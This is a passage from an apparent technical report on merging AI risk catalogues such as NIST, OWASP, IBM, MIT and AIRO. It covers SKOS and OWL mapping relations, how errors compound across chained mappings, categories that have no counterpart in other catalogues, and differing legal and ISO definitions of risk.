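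Several hubs already exist. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists crosswalks that other people have submitted. Each must map to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the general guide that the Generative AI Profile accompanies, so the framework is the hub of this collection, though it may not have been designed as one. OpenCRE has a purpose-built hub for security standards, a catalogue of common requirements, each linked to the relevant sections of the standards.

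OWASP's crosswalk instead maps four lists of vulnerabilities to 25 frameworks. This takes at most 100 sets of mappings, whereas mapping every pair of the 29 documents would take 406. The frameworks have no direct links to each other, so a user can get from one to another only through a vulnerability.

### What two mappings imply about a third

Set theory shows how much a program can infer from two mappings. In the table below, "within" means "subset of", "overlaps" means "intersects with", and every category is assumed to have at least one case.

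| A and B | B and C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| A is within B | B is within C | A is within C |
| A is within B | B and C share no cases | A and C share no cases |
| A overlaps B | B is within C | A is within C or overlaps it |
| A is within B | B overlaps C | A is within C, overlaps it or shares no cases with it |
| A contains B | C also contains B | A and C share some cases |
| A overlaps B | B overlaps C | Nothing |
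| A is within B | C is also within B | Nothing |

The first row is the useful one because a curator who has checked its first two mappings doesn't need to check the third. NIST's Confabulation is within OWASP's 2025 category Misinformation, which is within the 2026 category of the same name, so Confabulation must also be within the 2026 category.

The third row takes a little more work. IBM's Hallucination overlaps Misinformation 2025, so some outputs belong to both, and those outputs also belong to Misinformation 2026 because it covers everything in the 2025 category. Hallucination can't contain all of Misinformation 2026, or it would contain all of the 2025 category too. Hallucination must therefore either fall entirely within Misinformation 2026 or partly overlap it, and somebody has to read the definitions to tell which. The absurd answer that nobody would believe is a hallucination but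 falls outside Misinformation 2026, so the two categories overlap.

The last row matters most for a hub. NIST names both prompt injection and data poisoning as attacks under Information Security. OWASP has a separate entry for each, and both fit within NIST's category. These two mappings alone don't show whether the OWASP entries are identical, overlap or have nothing in common.

Prompt injection and data poisoning are quite different in practice. An attacker can inject a prompt while the chatbot is in use, whereas poisoning usually happens during training. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* recommends tracking where data came from, vetting data vendors and versioning datasets to reveal changes. None of these measures would stop an instruction hidden in a patient's letter, but a search through NIST's category would return the tests for both attacks. SC Media reports that OWASP's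 2026 list still has separate entries for prompt injection and poisoning, ranked first and fifth.

The hub also omits a connection between prompt injection and poisoning. In one of OWASP's attack scenarios, poor filtering lets an attacker use prompt injection to insert misleading data. A direct mapping could record that prompt injection sometimes leads to poisoning, but the hub records only that both entries fall under Information Security.

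NIST's twelve risks are too coarse to be the hub for security tests, because a hub needs to be detailed enough to capture the distinctions its users care about. They may be good enough for a table of contents.

### A hub made of small pieces

American schools have a similar problem with lists of what pupils should learn, and one solution uses a very detailed hub. Learning Commons' *Standards crosswalks* compares each state's standards with the Common Core, a set of standards that many states share. It breaks both down into small "learning components", then links two standards if they have at least one component in common. It also calculates the Jaccard index, which measures how much they overlap:

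J = shared components / (components of A + components of B − shared components)

Two standards with identical components score 1. A program can also derive the set relation from the lists of components. For example, if B has all of A's components and others, A is within B.

Curators could do the same with risks, for example by dividing false answers into three components: confident errors that contradict the model's data or input, hedged errors of the same kind, and confident errors copied from the training data. IBM's Hallucination would have the first two, and NIST's Confabulation would have the first and third. Their Jaccard index would be 1 / (2 + 2 − 1), or 0.33. Prompt injection and data poisoning could have separate components, so a program would no longer treat them as the same risk.

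The index counts components, though, and some are much more common than others. In the earlier example of Test-12, the chatbot gave 35 false answers that fit both definitions, 15 that fit only IBM's and five that fit only NIST's. If we count answers instead, the overlap is 35/55, or 0.64. The list of components is probably more useful than the score, because it shows what the two categories don't share. The harder problem is getting curators from different fields to agree on the components, and then to map every catalogue to them.

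### Which SKOS matches carry over

Of the SKOS matches, only exactMatch is transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. W3C deliberately did not make closeMatch transitive, to avoid "compound errors" when people combine mappings across more than two catalogues.

Such errors can build up even when every mapping is defensible. Suppose four categories cover cases 1–10, 3–12, 5–14 and 7–16. Each category shares eight of its ten cases with the next, so closeMatch is reasonable at every step. But the first and last categories share only four cases, and if the pattern continued for two more categories, the first and last would share none.

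W3C didn't make broadMatch transitive, although by set theory it should be, as in the first row of the table. If A has a broader match in B, and B has one in C, a reasoner can still use the more general relation broaderTransitive to conclude that C is somewhere above A in the hierarchy. Having two relations keeps the mappings a curator made separate from those that software inferred. SKOS also has no rule for combining different types of match. If A is an exact match for B, and B has a broader match in C, SKOS doesn't imply that C is broader than A, although most people would expect it to. A project that wants this inference has to add its own rule.

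relatedMatch should never carry over. If it did, the links on IBM's page for Hallucination, as Bagehorn and colleagues reproduce it, would lead someone looking for overreliance to Confabulation. But NIST puts over-reliance in a different category, Human-AI Configuration, which covers how people and AI systems work together. It adds that excessive trust can make the risk of confabulation worse, so the connection is real, but Confabulation is the wrong place to look for a test of whether nurses check the chatbot's answers.

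Links from different projects need even more care. Scarfone and colleagues warn that the way A supports B may differ from the way B supports C, because each mapping has its own purpose and assumptions. This applies to any two crosswalks on NIST's list. NIST states that listing a crosswalk doesn't imply that either document fully covers the other.

### How errors build up

Even with the right relations, a longer chain has more places to go wrong. If each mapping is right with probability 0.9 and the errors are independent, all the links in a chain are right with these probabilities:

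- one direct mapping: 0.90
- two mappings, through a hub: 0.9² = 0.81
- three mappings: 0.9³ = 0.73

Mapping errors are seldom independent, since a curator who misreads NIST's definition may get every mapping to it wrong. This has a limited effect, because the probability that all three mappings are right must be between 0.70 and 0.90 however the errors are related. The conclusion can also happen to be true when one of the mappings is wrong.

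The quality of each link matters much more. Farinha judged 63% of a small sample of raw embedding links wrong. If that rate held for the mappings to a hub, and the errors were independent, both links in a chain would be right only about 14% of the time. Chaining unreviewed suggestions is therefore a bad idea, even if it produces many mappings. SSSOM's default confidence of 1.0 makes this worse, because a chain of unrated mappings is then scored as certain.

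A wrong exactMatch does the most damage because the relation is symmetric and transitive. Suppose five catalogues each have a category for Hallucination, all linked by exactMatch, and four each have a category for Overreliance, linked the same way. If someone adds one exactMatch between the two groups, a reasoner will infer that every category in one matches every category in the other, resulting in 20 false matches.

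OWL's sameAs goes further by declaring two entries to be the same thing. This is especially risky on the web of data, where public databases link to each other's entries and a reasoner may combine links that different people made independently. W3C advises against using sameAs between catalogues and gives the example of "love" in one and "adoration" in another. The link would give each entry both names, and a reasoner would find a contradiction because SKOS allows only one preferred name per language.

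This check depends on the names being different. If a curator used sameAs to join the three "Model Poisoning" entries in NIST's attack index, it would not flag the merge.

### How a reasoner finds contradictions

An OWL reasoner such as HermiT tries to construct a situation in which every statement in the ontology is true. If every attempt fails, the statements contradict each other. Suppose an ontology has Hallucination under model outputs, Overreliance under human behaviour, and a rule that nothing can be both an output and a behaviour. If a curator then declares Hallucination and Overreliance equivalent, the reasoner will report that neither can have any members. Adding a specific hallucination to the ontology would then make the whole ontology inconsistent.

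AIRO 1.0 does not define any classes as mutually exclusive, so a project that builds on it would have to add those constraints before a reasoner could help much.

SKOS has a few built-in restrictions, and mappings from different curators can break one of them without disagreeing about any single pair. For example, suppose a merged file has these three mappings:

```
IBM: Hallucination            broadMatch      OWASP 2025: Misinformation
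OWASP 2025: Misinformation    broadMatch      OWASP 2026: Misinformation
IBM: Hallucination            relatedMatch    OWASP 2026: Misinformation
```

A careful curator could defend each mapping on its own, but a reasoner would reject the combination. The first two mappings imply that the 2026 category is somewhere above Hallucination in the hierarchy, and SKOS doesn't allow a concept to be marked as related to one above it.

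SKOS doesn't rule out other mistakes. W3C allows a file in which A has a broader match in B and B has a broader match in A, which is impossible if "broader" means covering more cases. Hong Sun describes another gap on a W3C mailing list. If one curator maps IBM's Hallucination exactly to Confabulation, and another maps Hallucination's parent, Robustness, exactly to Confabulation too, a reasoner will infer that Hallucination and Robustness match exactly. SKOS doesn't treat this as a contradiction, because it forbids linking the same two concepts by both exactMatch and broadMatch but has no such rule for exactMatch and the ordinary parent links inside a catalogue. Sun notes that a project can write its own check for this pattern, but the check would no longer be based on the SKOS standard.

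### Choosing the most probable combination

A reasoner can identify a set of statements that can't all be true, but it can't determine which one is wrong. Biomedical projects often face this problem because they combine large vocabularies, and many of the mappings between them are disputed. Mondo, an ontology that merges several disease vocabularies, uses probability to choose among conflicting mappings.

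The general method is to give each candidate mapping a probability, discard every combination that a reasoner finds contradictory, and choose the most probable one left. For the three mappings above, suppose curators give probabilities of 0.8, 0.95 and 0.6, in that order, and treat them as independent. The probability of keeping the first two and rejecting the third is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.304. Keeping all three is impossible, which removes 0.456 of the total probability and leaves 0.544. Dividing by 0.544 gives the final probabilities:

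| Combination | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all three | 0.456 | 0 |
| Keep the two broadMatch mappings | 0.304 | 0.56 |
| Keep the second broadMatch and the relatedMatch | 0.114 | 0.21 |
| Keep the first broadMatch and the relatedMatch | 0.024 | 0.04 |
| Keep one mapping or none | 0.102 | 0.19 |

The program would keep the two broadMatch mappings. But 56% is not much better than a coin flip, so it should also send the case to a curator. The number of combinations doubles with each disputed mapping and passes a billion with 30 of them, so a practical program has to divide the mappings into small groups that don't affect each other.

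The method's results depend on how accurate the probabilities are. If the curator of the relatedMatch had entered 0.85 instead of 0.6, the program would have kept that mapping and rejected the first broadMatch. Few people can say reliably whether they are 60% or 85% sure about a mapping. A project with a large file of reviewed mappings can estimate how often each method or curator is right, but AI risk catalogues mostly lack such records. For now, the calculation seems more useful for deciding which conflicts to review first than for settling them. It also assumes that at least one mapping is wrong, whereas two publishers may simply disagree.

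### Checking statements that a language model wrote

Language models can write OWL and propose mappings, but their mistakes may be hard to see. *Automating AI Risk Profiling with LLM-Engineered OWL Axioms and Reasoning* (Goyal, Kamath and Sunder, 2026) studied this at Siemens, which assesses AI projects with a questionnaire of 33 yes-or-no attributes and 63 rules. One rule flags hallucination if a system has an AI model and produces text, audio, images or video. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate such rules into OWL, using AIRO and a Siemens extension with 130 classes, and checked each translation with HermiT.

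The model needed three attempts to find a pattern that worked. Its first version of the hallucination rule used one name for both a class and an individual hazard, and HermiT rejected it. The second version was valid OWL but implied that any system meeting the conditions *was* a hallucination hazard, so an HR chatbot became a kind of hazard. The third correctly gave the chatbot a link to the hazard. Goyal and colleagues sorted the errors they met into five types:

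| Error | How it came to light | Visible in the file? |
|---|---|---|
| One name for a class and an individual | HermiT | No |
| Wrong web address for an imported ontology | Failed import in an ontology editor | Partly |
| An AI system classified as a hazard | HermiT and a test case | No |
| An output labelled too generally for a rule to recognise | A rule that failed to apply | No |
| Reusable rules and project data in one file | Reasoning in the deployed database | No |

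The paper's abstract goes further and states that only a formal reasoner can detect the four invisible types. The paper's own table doesn't support this, because it lists only two of them as detected by HermiT. Even the first of those is less clear than it looks, because OWL 2 generally allows one name to serve as both a class and an individual, and VAIR uses its entries in both ways. The contradiction therefore probably depended on something else in the file.

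The fourth error is the most worrying for a merged ontology. The model had labelled the chatbot's output with a general class for types of output, but the rule needed the specific class "Text". HermiT correctly inferred nothing, because the general class did not identify the output as text. Nobody would notice the missing hazard without knowing that the rule should have applied.

After corrections, the system found the same hazards as the experts on 15 representative rules for two projects. Over all 50 rules, it flagged 42 hazards for the HR chatbot and 11 for a voice assistant, each in under a second. These results are encouraging but not strong evidence, because the researchers invented the HR chatbot to trigger as many rules as possible, and only the voice assistant was real. They also tested only one model, which is now old. They report that every rule needed at least one correction,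 but not how often each type of error occurred.

These rules are different from mappings between catalogues, but curators can test both the same way. They can write down a few searches with known answers and run them whenever someone changes the ontology. For example, a search from NIST's Confabulation must find Test-12, and a search for evidence of accurate answers must not find a training course for nurses. A reasoner would accept an ontology that failed both tests, as long as its statements didn't contradict each other.

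## Categories that conflict or have no counterpart

Some pairs of categories don't fit any standard mapping relation well. One may be an attack and the other an injury, or a publisher may list something that others don't consider a risk. Recording such a pair as relatedMatch is rarely wrong, because the relation is so vague, but it causes problems when a program later counts the link as evidence that a company has dealt with a risk.

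Curators have better repairs, though each one loses something:

| Repair | What the curator does | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Split a category | Divides a broad category and maps each part separately | The publisher hasn't approved the parts, and existing evidence belongs to the undivided category |
| Add an intermediate concept | Creates an entry that both categories link to | Simplicity, since somebody has to define and maintain another entry |
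| Link cause and effect | Records that one category can lead to the other | Any sense of how often it does, unless the curator adds it |
| Record partial overlap | States that the categories share some cases | Most automatic inferences, because overlap implies so little |
| Record that no match exists | Names the catalogue searched and the missing category | A route to related material, and the record may be wrong for the next edition |

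### An attack and an injury

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, list nine types of harm and 69 specific harms. They drew on a public database of more than 1,500 AI incidents and issues, and left out causes so that the list would not depend on any particular technology. One type is physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to property. This category does not overlap with OWASP's prompt injection, but a prompt injection hidden in a patient's letter could lead to an injury.

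Cause-and-effect links are the natural way to connect categories that have no counterpart, but there are too many possible links. Ten OWASP entries and 69 harms make 690 pairs, and with enough imagination a curator could find a causal path for most of them. An intermediate concept such as "false answer" means the curator doesn't have to compare every entry with every harm. Prompt injection can lead to a false answer, and a false answer can lead to an injury.

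However, a program that follows both links will report that prompt injection can injure patients, even if an attacker can only affect answers about visiting hours. The general categories omit the details that determine whether the chain is possible in this hospital, so someone has to check it against the actual system.

Activities cause the same problem. Galdon Clavell and colleagues map their category for discriminatory outcomes to a clause in ISO 42001 (a standard for managing AI) that requires organisations to assess impacts. They avoid exactMatch because a harm and an activity are different kinds of thing. They record a closeMatch instead, but it is hard to think of a search in which discrimination and an impact assessment are interchangeable. A relation such as "requires an assessment of" would be more accurate.

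### One broad category and several narrow ones

OWASP's prompt injection and data poisoning each have a correct broadMatch in NIST's Information Security. But that category also includes the use of AI to attack other systems, which safeguards for every OWASP entry mapped to it would not address. SKOS can list a category's narrower matches but cannot record whether the list is complete.

A curator can split Information Security into "attacks on AI systems" and "attacks that AI makes easier" and map the OWASP entries to the first part. NIST has no codes for these parts, so anyone reporting to someone who uses NIST's list has to recombine them. Someone also has to read any security review already filed under Information Security to find out which part it belongs to.

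It isn't obvious when to stop splitting risks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues split a risk if assessing it would take two different methods, and merge two risks if auditors would always test them together. The rule is sensible for auditors, but Eticas doesn't apply it strictly. Its category for leaks of sensitive information includes both disclosure, where a model reveals something a user entered, and memorisation, where it reveals something from its training data. Eticas tests these with different methods and grades them on different scales. On a public benchmark, an early version of GPT-4 disclosed e-mail addresses in 51% of trials when given one example of such a disclosure. Eticas graded this 4 out of 5 for severity. The same rate for memorisation would have been a 5, because users don't know the data are there. Eticas calls the two "mechanisms" of one risk, which keeps the list of risks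 short but still splits them one level down.

Merging can also make old evidence look broader than it is. Eticas ran its test on e-mail addresses when the category covered only personal data. It has since added confidential business information, including trade secrets, to the category, so the test can appear to cover those too. Eticas records which taxonomy version each audit used, so a careful reader can find out what the auditors tested, but a program that uses only the current category can't.

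### Catalogues that divide risks differently

The IBM Atlas groups risks by where they originate, such as a model's inputs or outputs, while the MIT repository's domain taxonomy groups them mostly by the kind of harm. IBM's output risks and MIT's "Privacy & security" therefore overlap. A chatbot that reveals a patient's address belongs in both categories, a hallucination only in IBM's, and an attack on the training data only in MIT's. Most of the top-level categories in the two catalogues probably overlap in this way, so recording each overlap would take work and give the user almost no information.

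Slattery and colleagues tried to combine 74 documents that categorized AI risks in different ways. Some described how, when or why a risk arises, and others listed specific hazards and harms. Entries from one group didn't fit the categories of the other, so the researchers built two taxonomies and classified most of the entries in both.

Three examples show how the causal taxonomy (entity, intent and timing) and the domain taxonomy work together:

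| Risk | Entity | Intent | Timing | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker hides an instruction in a document | Human | Intentional | After deployment | Privacy & security |
| A chatbot invents a fact | AI | Unintentional | After deployment | Misinformation |
| Training and running a model uses electricity | Depends on the source's wording | Unintentional | Other (both) | Socioeconomic & environmental harm |

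With two sets of labels, the hospital can search for unintended privacy risks, which require different safeguards than theft does. The repository attributes 60% of its entries on privacy leaks to AI systems and 26% to humans. It attributes 78% of its entries on vulnerabilities in AI systems and attacks on them to humans.

However, the labels record what a source wrote, not necessarily what causes the risk. The researchers labelled 46% of the environmental entries as caused by AI systems, 29% as caused by humans and the rest as "Other". These labels differ because the sources describe the same kind of harm in different ways, not because the harm has different physical causes.

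#### How MIT coded the entries that fitted poorly

Many of the awkward cases were coded as "Other", which accounts for 20% of the coded entries for entity, 30% for intent and 25% for timing. For timing, it includes both risks that arise before and after deployment, such as energy use, and risks whose source doesn't give a time. An early version of the causal taxonomy had separate codes for "both" and "unclear", but Slattery and colleagues combined them to keep the scheme simple. This made the coding easier but mixed a fact about the risk with a gap in the source. A merged ontology should keep the two separate, since a database can easily store two values or none.

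The researchers assigned each entry to the single most relevant category in the domain taxonomy, although they acknowledge that many risks span several. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could go under misinformation or malicious actors. Misinformation is the smallest domain, with 5% of the entries, but a subdomain of malicious actors that includes disinformation has another 6%. Someone who looked only at the domain totals could conclude that the literature neglects false content more than it does.

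The causal taxonomy has no codes for 245 entries. The researchers found 136 too vague and decided that 87 weren't risks by their definition, which leaves 22 unexplained. One reviewer coded each entry and discussed it with the team when necessary. Nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) argues that the two taxonomies don't cleanly separate causes from effects. Its example is the domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations, which could just as well be a list of causes. The criticism is fair, because a model's lack of robustness may cause false answers, which have their own domain. The paper instead uses one taxonomy only for harms and another for sources of risk, but its list of harms includes cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, which are also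 causes by the same standard. It concludes that there is "no obvious best way" to arrange a long list of risk sources.

Giving each risk two sets of labels, as the MIT design does, is still the best available way to merge catalogues that divide risks differently. This is more complex than a single hierarchy and doubles the coding work, but nobody has to decide whether a data leak is really an output problem or a privacy problem.

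### One name for two concepts

Taxonomies use "agency" for different risks, and the word may cause more confusion than "privacy", the usual example, now that companies are deploying AI agents. OWASP's list has "Excessive Agency", which is about machines with too much agency. The MIT repository has a subdomain called "Loss of human agency and autonomy", in which people hand over important decisions or lose control of them. A program that compared names would probably link the two by mistake.

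"Autonomy" also has conflicting meanings. Abercrombie and colleagues use it for a type of harm in which people lose the ability to make decisions or control their identity. Gipiškis and colleagues use it for an AI system's ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human supervision.

Here the curator should keep separate entries, add a note such as "of people" or "of AI systems" to each name, and record that the entries are not an exact match. A cause-and-effect link between them may also be justified, because an agent with too many permissions can take decisions away from staff. The notes change the publishers' wording, so the database also needs to keep the original names.

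A publisher may also want to keep categories with similar names separate. Abercrombie and colleagues list the deterioration of a person's health separately from damage to public health. If a curator merged these, a mistake that injured one patient would count as damage to public health.

### Environmental Impacts and Unbounded Consumption

NIST's Environmental Impacts covers the effects of the heavy computing needed to train and run generative models, including damage to ecosystems. OWASP's nearest entry seems to be *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which describes an application that lets users make excessive and uncontrolled use of a model. It lists denial of service, financial loss, theft of the model and slower service as results. Both definitions mention high demand for computing, so a program that compares text could easily propose a match.

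Some cases fall under environmental impacts or Unbounded Consumption but not both. Training a model for three months uses a lot of electricity even if no user ever sends an excessive request. Someone who copies a model through carefully chosen queries commits a theft that has little to do with the environment. The categories overlap when an attacker floods a chatbot with requests, because the extra computing uses electricity. A curator could record that Unbounded Consumption can contribute to environmental impacts, but the link would be weak because ordinary use and training also contribute.

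OWASP's list has no counterpart to NIST's category for environmental harm, and the curator should record that. The 2026 edition doesn't seem to change this. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a vendor's glossary, summarises the new entry in terms of cost, denial of service and model copying. None of the other nine names SC Media lists is a more likely place for environmental harm.

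The record of a missing category should give the reason it is missing as well as the edition. OWASP's list covers application security, so environmental harm is outside its scope, and nobody needs to keep looking for it there. Other categories may be missing because they are too new or somebody overlooked them, and those are worth checking again.

*Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) compared 52 case studies from MITRE ATLAS with OWASP's Top 10 and found substantial but uneven agreement, with gaps in both directions. Some OWASP categories rarely appeared in the ATLAS cases, and OWASP had no category for the steps attackers take to prepare. The second gap makes sense because OWASP lists an application's weaknesses, and attackers prepare before they reach the application.

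Galdon Clavell and colleagues call their policy "named gaps over weak matches". When they checked their taxonomy against NIST's twelve risks, they found that it covered seven directly, four partially and one, intellectual property, not at all. They note that their category for leaks of sensitive information includes proprietary data, but they don't count this as coverage of intellectual property and instead tell users to add another framework. This leaves a gap in their table, but it helps a customer with a copyright problem more than a weak match would.

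### When publishers disagree about what counts as a risk

The MIT repository has a subdomain for AI welfare and rights, which covers how people should treat AI systems that might be sentient. Slattery and colleagues found it in only two of their 74 documents. They argue that it deserves attention until people can confidently rule out sentience in advanced systems. Someone who thinks software can't be harmed would leave out this subdomain, and NIST's 2024 profile excludes speculative risks, even ones that might turn out to be real.

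A taxonomy may have no category for AI welfare because its publisher considered it and rejected it, excluded it by a general rule, or never thought about it. Recording only that the category has no match doesn't distinguish between these cases. The ontology should instead record each publisher's judgement separately, with its reason if there is one. The database then has no single count of AI risks, and users have to decide whose judgement to follow.

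A merged ontology can hide disagreement about what counts as a risk. Slattery and colleagues discarded 87 entries, including "Governance - Regulation", because its source didn't explain how regulation was a risk. That was reasonable for a survey, but if a merged ontology deleted the entry, a company that had filed documents under it would no longer find them. Keeping the entry and marking it as "not a risk by MIT's definition" avoids this. Laws and management standards add to the disagreement because they define "risk" differently.

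Whether a behaviour counts as a risk also depends on how the system is used. Gipiškis and colleagues note that producing falsehoods can be a failure to tell the truth or an ability to write fiction. A hospital and a novelist could reasonably disagree about whether it belongs on a list of risks.

### How a loose link creates false coverage

Suppose the hospital asks the chatbot company about four NIST risks. The company has a program that checks answers against the patient's record, a filter for hidden instructions, and a limit on how many requests each user can send. It has filed the limit under Unbounded Consumption, the category where OWASP recommends such limits.

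A hurried curator has linked Unbounded Consumption to two NIST risks with relatedMatch. The link to Environmental Impacts is there because both involve heavy computing. The link to Intellectual Property is there because OWASP mentions the theft of intellectual property through copying a model. The company's software follows every link and marks a risk as covered if it finds a safeguard:

| NIST risk | Safeguard found | Link to the NIST risk | Loose report | What the safeguard does |
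|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Record checker | closeMatch from IBM's Hallucination | Covered | Catches false answers that contradict the record, but not other invented facts |
| Information Security | Document filter | broadMatch from OWASP's Prompt Injection | Covered | Blocks one kind of attack on the chatbot |
| Environmental Impacts | Request limit | relatedMatch from OWASP's Unbounded Consumption | Covered | Stops extreme use, but doesn't reduce the electricity for training or normal use |
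| Intellectual Property | Request limit | relatedMatch from OWASP's Unbounded Consumption | Covered | Makes the model harder to copy, but doesn't stop it from reproducing copyrighted text |

The loose report gives a score of four out of four, and half of that score comes from the request limit. If staff never reach the limit in normal work, it doesn't reduce the chatbot's electricity use. It also doesn't stop the chatbot from copying a page from a medical textbook. A fairer result is that the company has partly covered two risks and left two open.

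Stopping the reporting software from following relatedMatch links would fix the last two rows but not the first two, because a mapping relates whole categories and the company's safeguards cover only part of their categories. Even an exactMatch would show only that a safeguard is relevant to both categories, so the report also has to state what each safeguard does, and preferably how well it worked in a test.

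Summary tables can create the same impression even when every link is correct. A table by Galdon Clavell and colleagues compares their eight public categories with 18 frameworks. It marks a category as strongly covered by a framework if *any* of the category's subcategories has a close or exact match there. This shows which frameworks deal with a subject at all, but a reader could take the mark to mean that the framework covers the whole category.

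They also point out that a table with their own categories as rows can't show a category they lack, so they checked in the other direction too, starting from NIST's list. The chatbot company should likewise start from the hospital's list. OWASP's crosswalk, which it offers as a way to find gaps, starts from OWASP's own vulnerabilities, so it won't show a gap for a risk that isn't on its source lists.

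### The argument for and against one vocabulary

These repairs would be unnecessary if everyone used the same categories. Slattery and colleagues found that the average document covered only eight of their 24 subdomains, so a company that relies on one existing list will probably miss some risks. Publishers also keep rewriting the same parts, with more than three quarters of the documents including socioeconomic or environmental harms. The researchers hope their repository will reduce this duplication. The US–EU Trade and Technology Council has called shared terminologies and taxonomies "essential" for making the two sides' approaches to AI work together.

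A single vocabulary would also help with counting incidents. Abercrombie and colleagues report that the two databases that accept AI incident reports from the public define harm differently and produce inconsistent results. Adding their totals together therefore doesn't give a meaningful number.

Opponents of a single framework argue that categories work because someone designed them for a task. Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that researchers benefit from comprehensive catalogues, developers from an arrangement by stage of development, policymakers from principles, and auditors from risks they can test. In their view, "The ecosystem needs multiple frameworks, not convergence on one". Eticas, which publishes one of those frameworks, has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but these groups do have different needs.

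Supporters of a single vocabulary can reply that people's tasks explain why they arrange risks differently, but not why they define them differently. A developer and an auditor could sort the same entries differently, as the MIT repository does with its two taxonomies. But it is hard to see which task requires NIST to include only confident falsehoods while IBM includes hesitant ones. Many such differences are probably accidents, and removing them would have little downside apart from the effort of agreeing.

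Whoever chooses the entries in a shared ontology will leave things out. Slattery and colleagues based their domain taxonomy on Laura Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy because it was among the most cited and most comprehensive. But the 2022 taxonomy was written for language models and had no categories for failures of AI systems, attacks on them, or competition between developers. If everyone had adopted it that year, they would all have had the same gaps, and fewer other lists to compare it with to find them. Abercrombie and colleagues quote a UN advisory body that called a comprehensive list of AI risks "for all time" a "fool's errand", but they think a clear taxonomy of harms is still worth building.

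The case against a single vocabulary is stronger for catalogues than for incident counts, because links between catalogues can remove much of the duplicate work while keeping the independent lists that expose gaps. If one incident database counts only actual injuries and another includes near misses, a mapping can show that the totals shouldn't be added, but it can't convert one total into the other. Someone would have to reread the cases to do that, so organisations that want a joint count need to agree on a definition before they start.

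## Different definitions of risk in standards and law

Nearly every framework for managing AI has organisations assess their risks, but two frameworks' assessments may be about different people's losses, and a system that is high-risk under one can be low-risk under the other. A curator who overlooks this could easily link one framework's "risk assessment" to the other's with an exactMatch.

### Harm to people or effects on objectives

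Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of "the probability of an occurrence of ...". ISO 31073, the risk vocabulary on which many of AIRO's definitions are based, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and notes that the effect can be positive. Golpayegani and colleagues point out that the Act focuses on harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, while ISO covers an organisation's objectives in general.

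For the chatbot company, the chance of losing the hospital's contract is a risk under ISO's definition, and so is the chance that the chatbot will sell better than expected. Neither is the kind of risk the Act covers. Harm to a patient counts under ISO's definition only if it affects one of the company's objectives. It usually does, but a company that considered only money could rate the harm as minor because its insurance would pay.

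ISO has a second definition of risk in ISO Guide 51, which underlies safety standards for products such as medical devices, so a mapping to "ISO's definition of risk" has to specify the ISO document. Matrix Requirements' *Risk Management under the AI Act*, a vendor's guide, notes that the Act's wording matches Guide 51. The first draft of the Act didn't define risk, and the Commission said unofficially that EU product law already did.

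*AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard for the Act from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, follows the product-safety definition. The draft is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", which is what a company's ISO-style risk register is usually for. It counts damage to property or the environment only when that damage can affect people's health, safety or rights. The Act is slightly broader, because its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property or the environment in its own right.

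The Act also separately defines "systemic risk" for the most capable general-purpose AI models. A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, and a model's reach alone can cause that impact. A curator who treated systemic risk as an ordinary risk with a high severity score would miss the market-impact condition.

### Risk by list or by measurement

The frameworks also differ in how they decide that a system is risky. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan. A system's level depends mainly on whether its intended purpose is on a list.

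*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes the approach of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as contextual, measured and iterative. The framework has four functions: Govern sets roles and policies, Map establishes the context, Measure assesses the risks, and Manage deals with them. It treats risk as arising from technology, people and institutions together, so the same software can be riskier in one place than in another.

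Suppose two hospitals use the triage chatbot, and at each it gives 100 patients the wrong urgency level in a year. Nurses catch 95 of the mistakes at the first hospital and 60 at the second. The remaining mistakes affect 5 patients at the first and 40 at the second, so the measured risk is eight times as high at the second. The Act would put the chatbot in the same category at both hospitals because its purpose is the same.

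Once a system is high-risk, Article 9 of the Act requires a risk-management system, and the draft European standard has a section on estimating risks. The list determines who has to do this work, and the Act's definition of risk guides how they do it. "High-risk" in the Act is therefore a legal category, and a program shouldn't treat it as the top of a scale of measured risk.

### Does AIRO's definition reconcile them?

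AIRO defines risk as a state of uncertainty that could cause harm, combining uncertainty from ISO's definition with harm from the EU AI Act's. This is practical because a hospital can record a risk before anyone has estimated how likely it is.

Soler and colleagues argued that the ISO documents treat risk from the organisation's side and miss what the Act is meant to protect. Partly in response, Golpayegani and colleagues separated consequences, which can stay inside the organisation, from impacts, which always reach beyond it. This split covers both the organisation's point of view and the Act's.

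Four possible events at the hospital show how far this works:

| Possible event | Risk under the AI Act? | Risk under ISO 31073? | Place in AIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false answer delays a patient's treatment | Yes | Yes, if it affects an objective | Impact |
| The false answer costs the company its contract | Probably not | Yes | Consequence |
| The chatbot cuts waiting times more than planned | No | Yes, a positive one | None |
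| The chatbot's electricity use damages the environment | Unclear, because Article 3 doesn't define harm | Yes, if it affects an objective | Impact |

AIRO represents harms well but cannot represent a purely positive risk, since every AIRO risk must be able to cause harm. This hardly matters for merging risk catalogues, which list only negative risks, but it would be a problem for a company that wanted to import an ISO-style register in which managers weigh possible gains against losses.

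A more serious limit is that a shared definition of risk doesn't settle how the Act classifies a system. The five concepts that Golpayegani and colleagues use to identify high-risk systems under the Act, such as domain and purpose, all belong to the half of AIRO that describes the system and its use. A program can therefore classify the chatbot as high-risk without any data on its risks. Even a complete list of those risks, with likelihoods and severities, wouldn't be enough for the program to determine which legal category applies.

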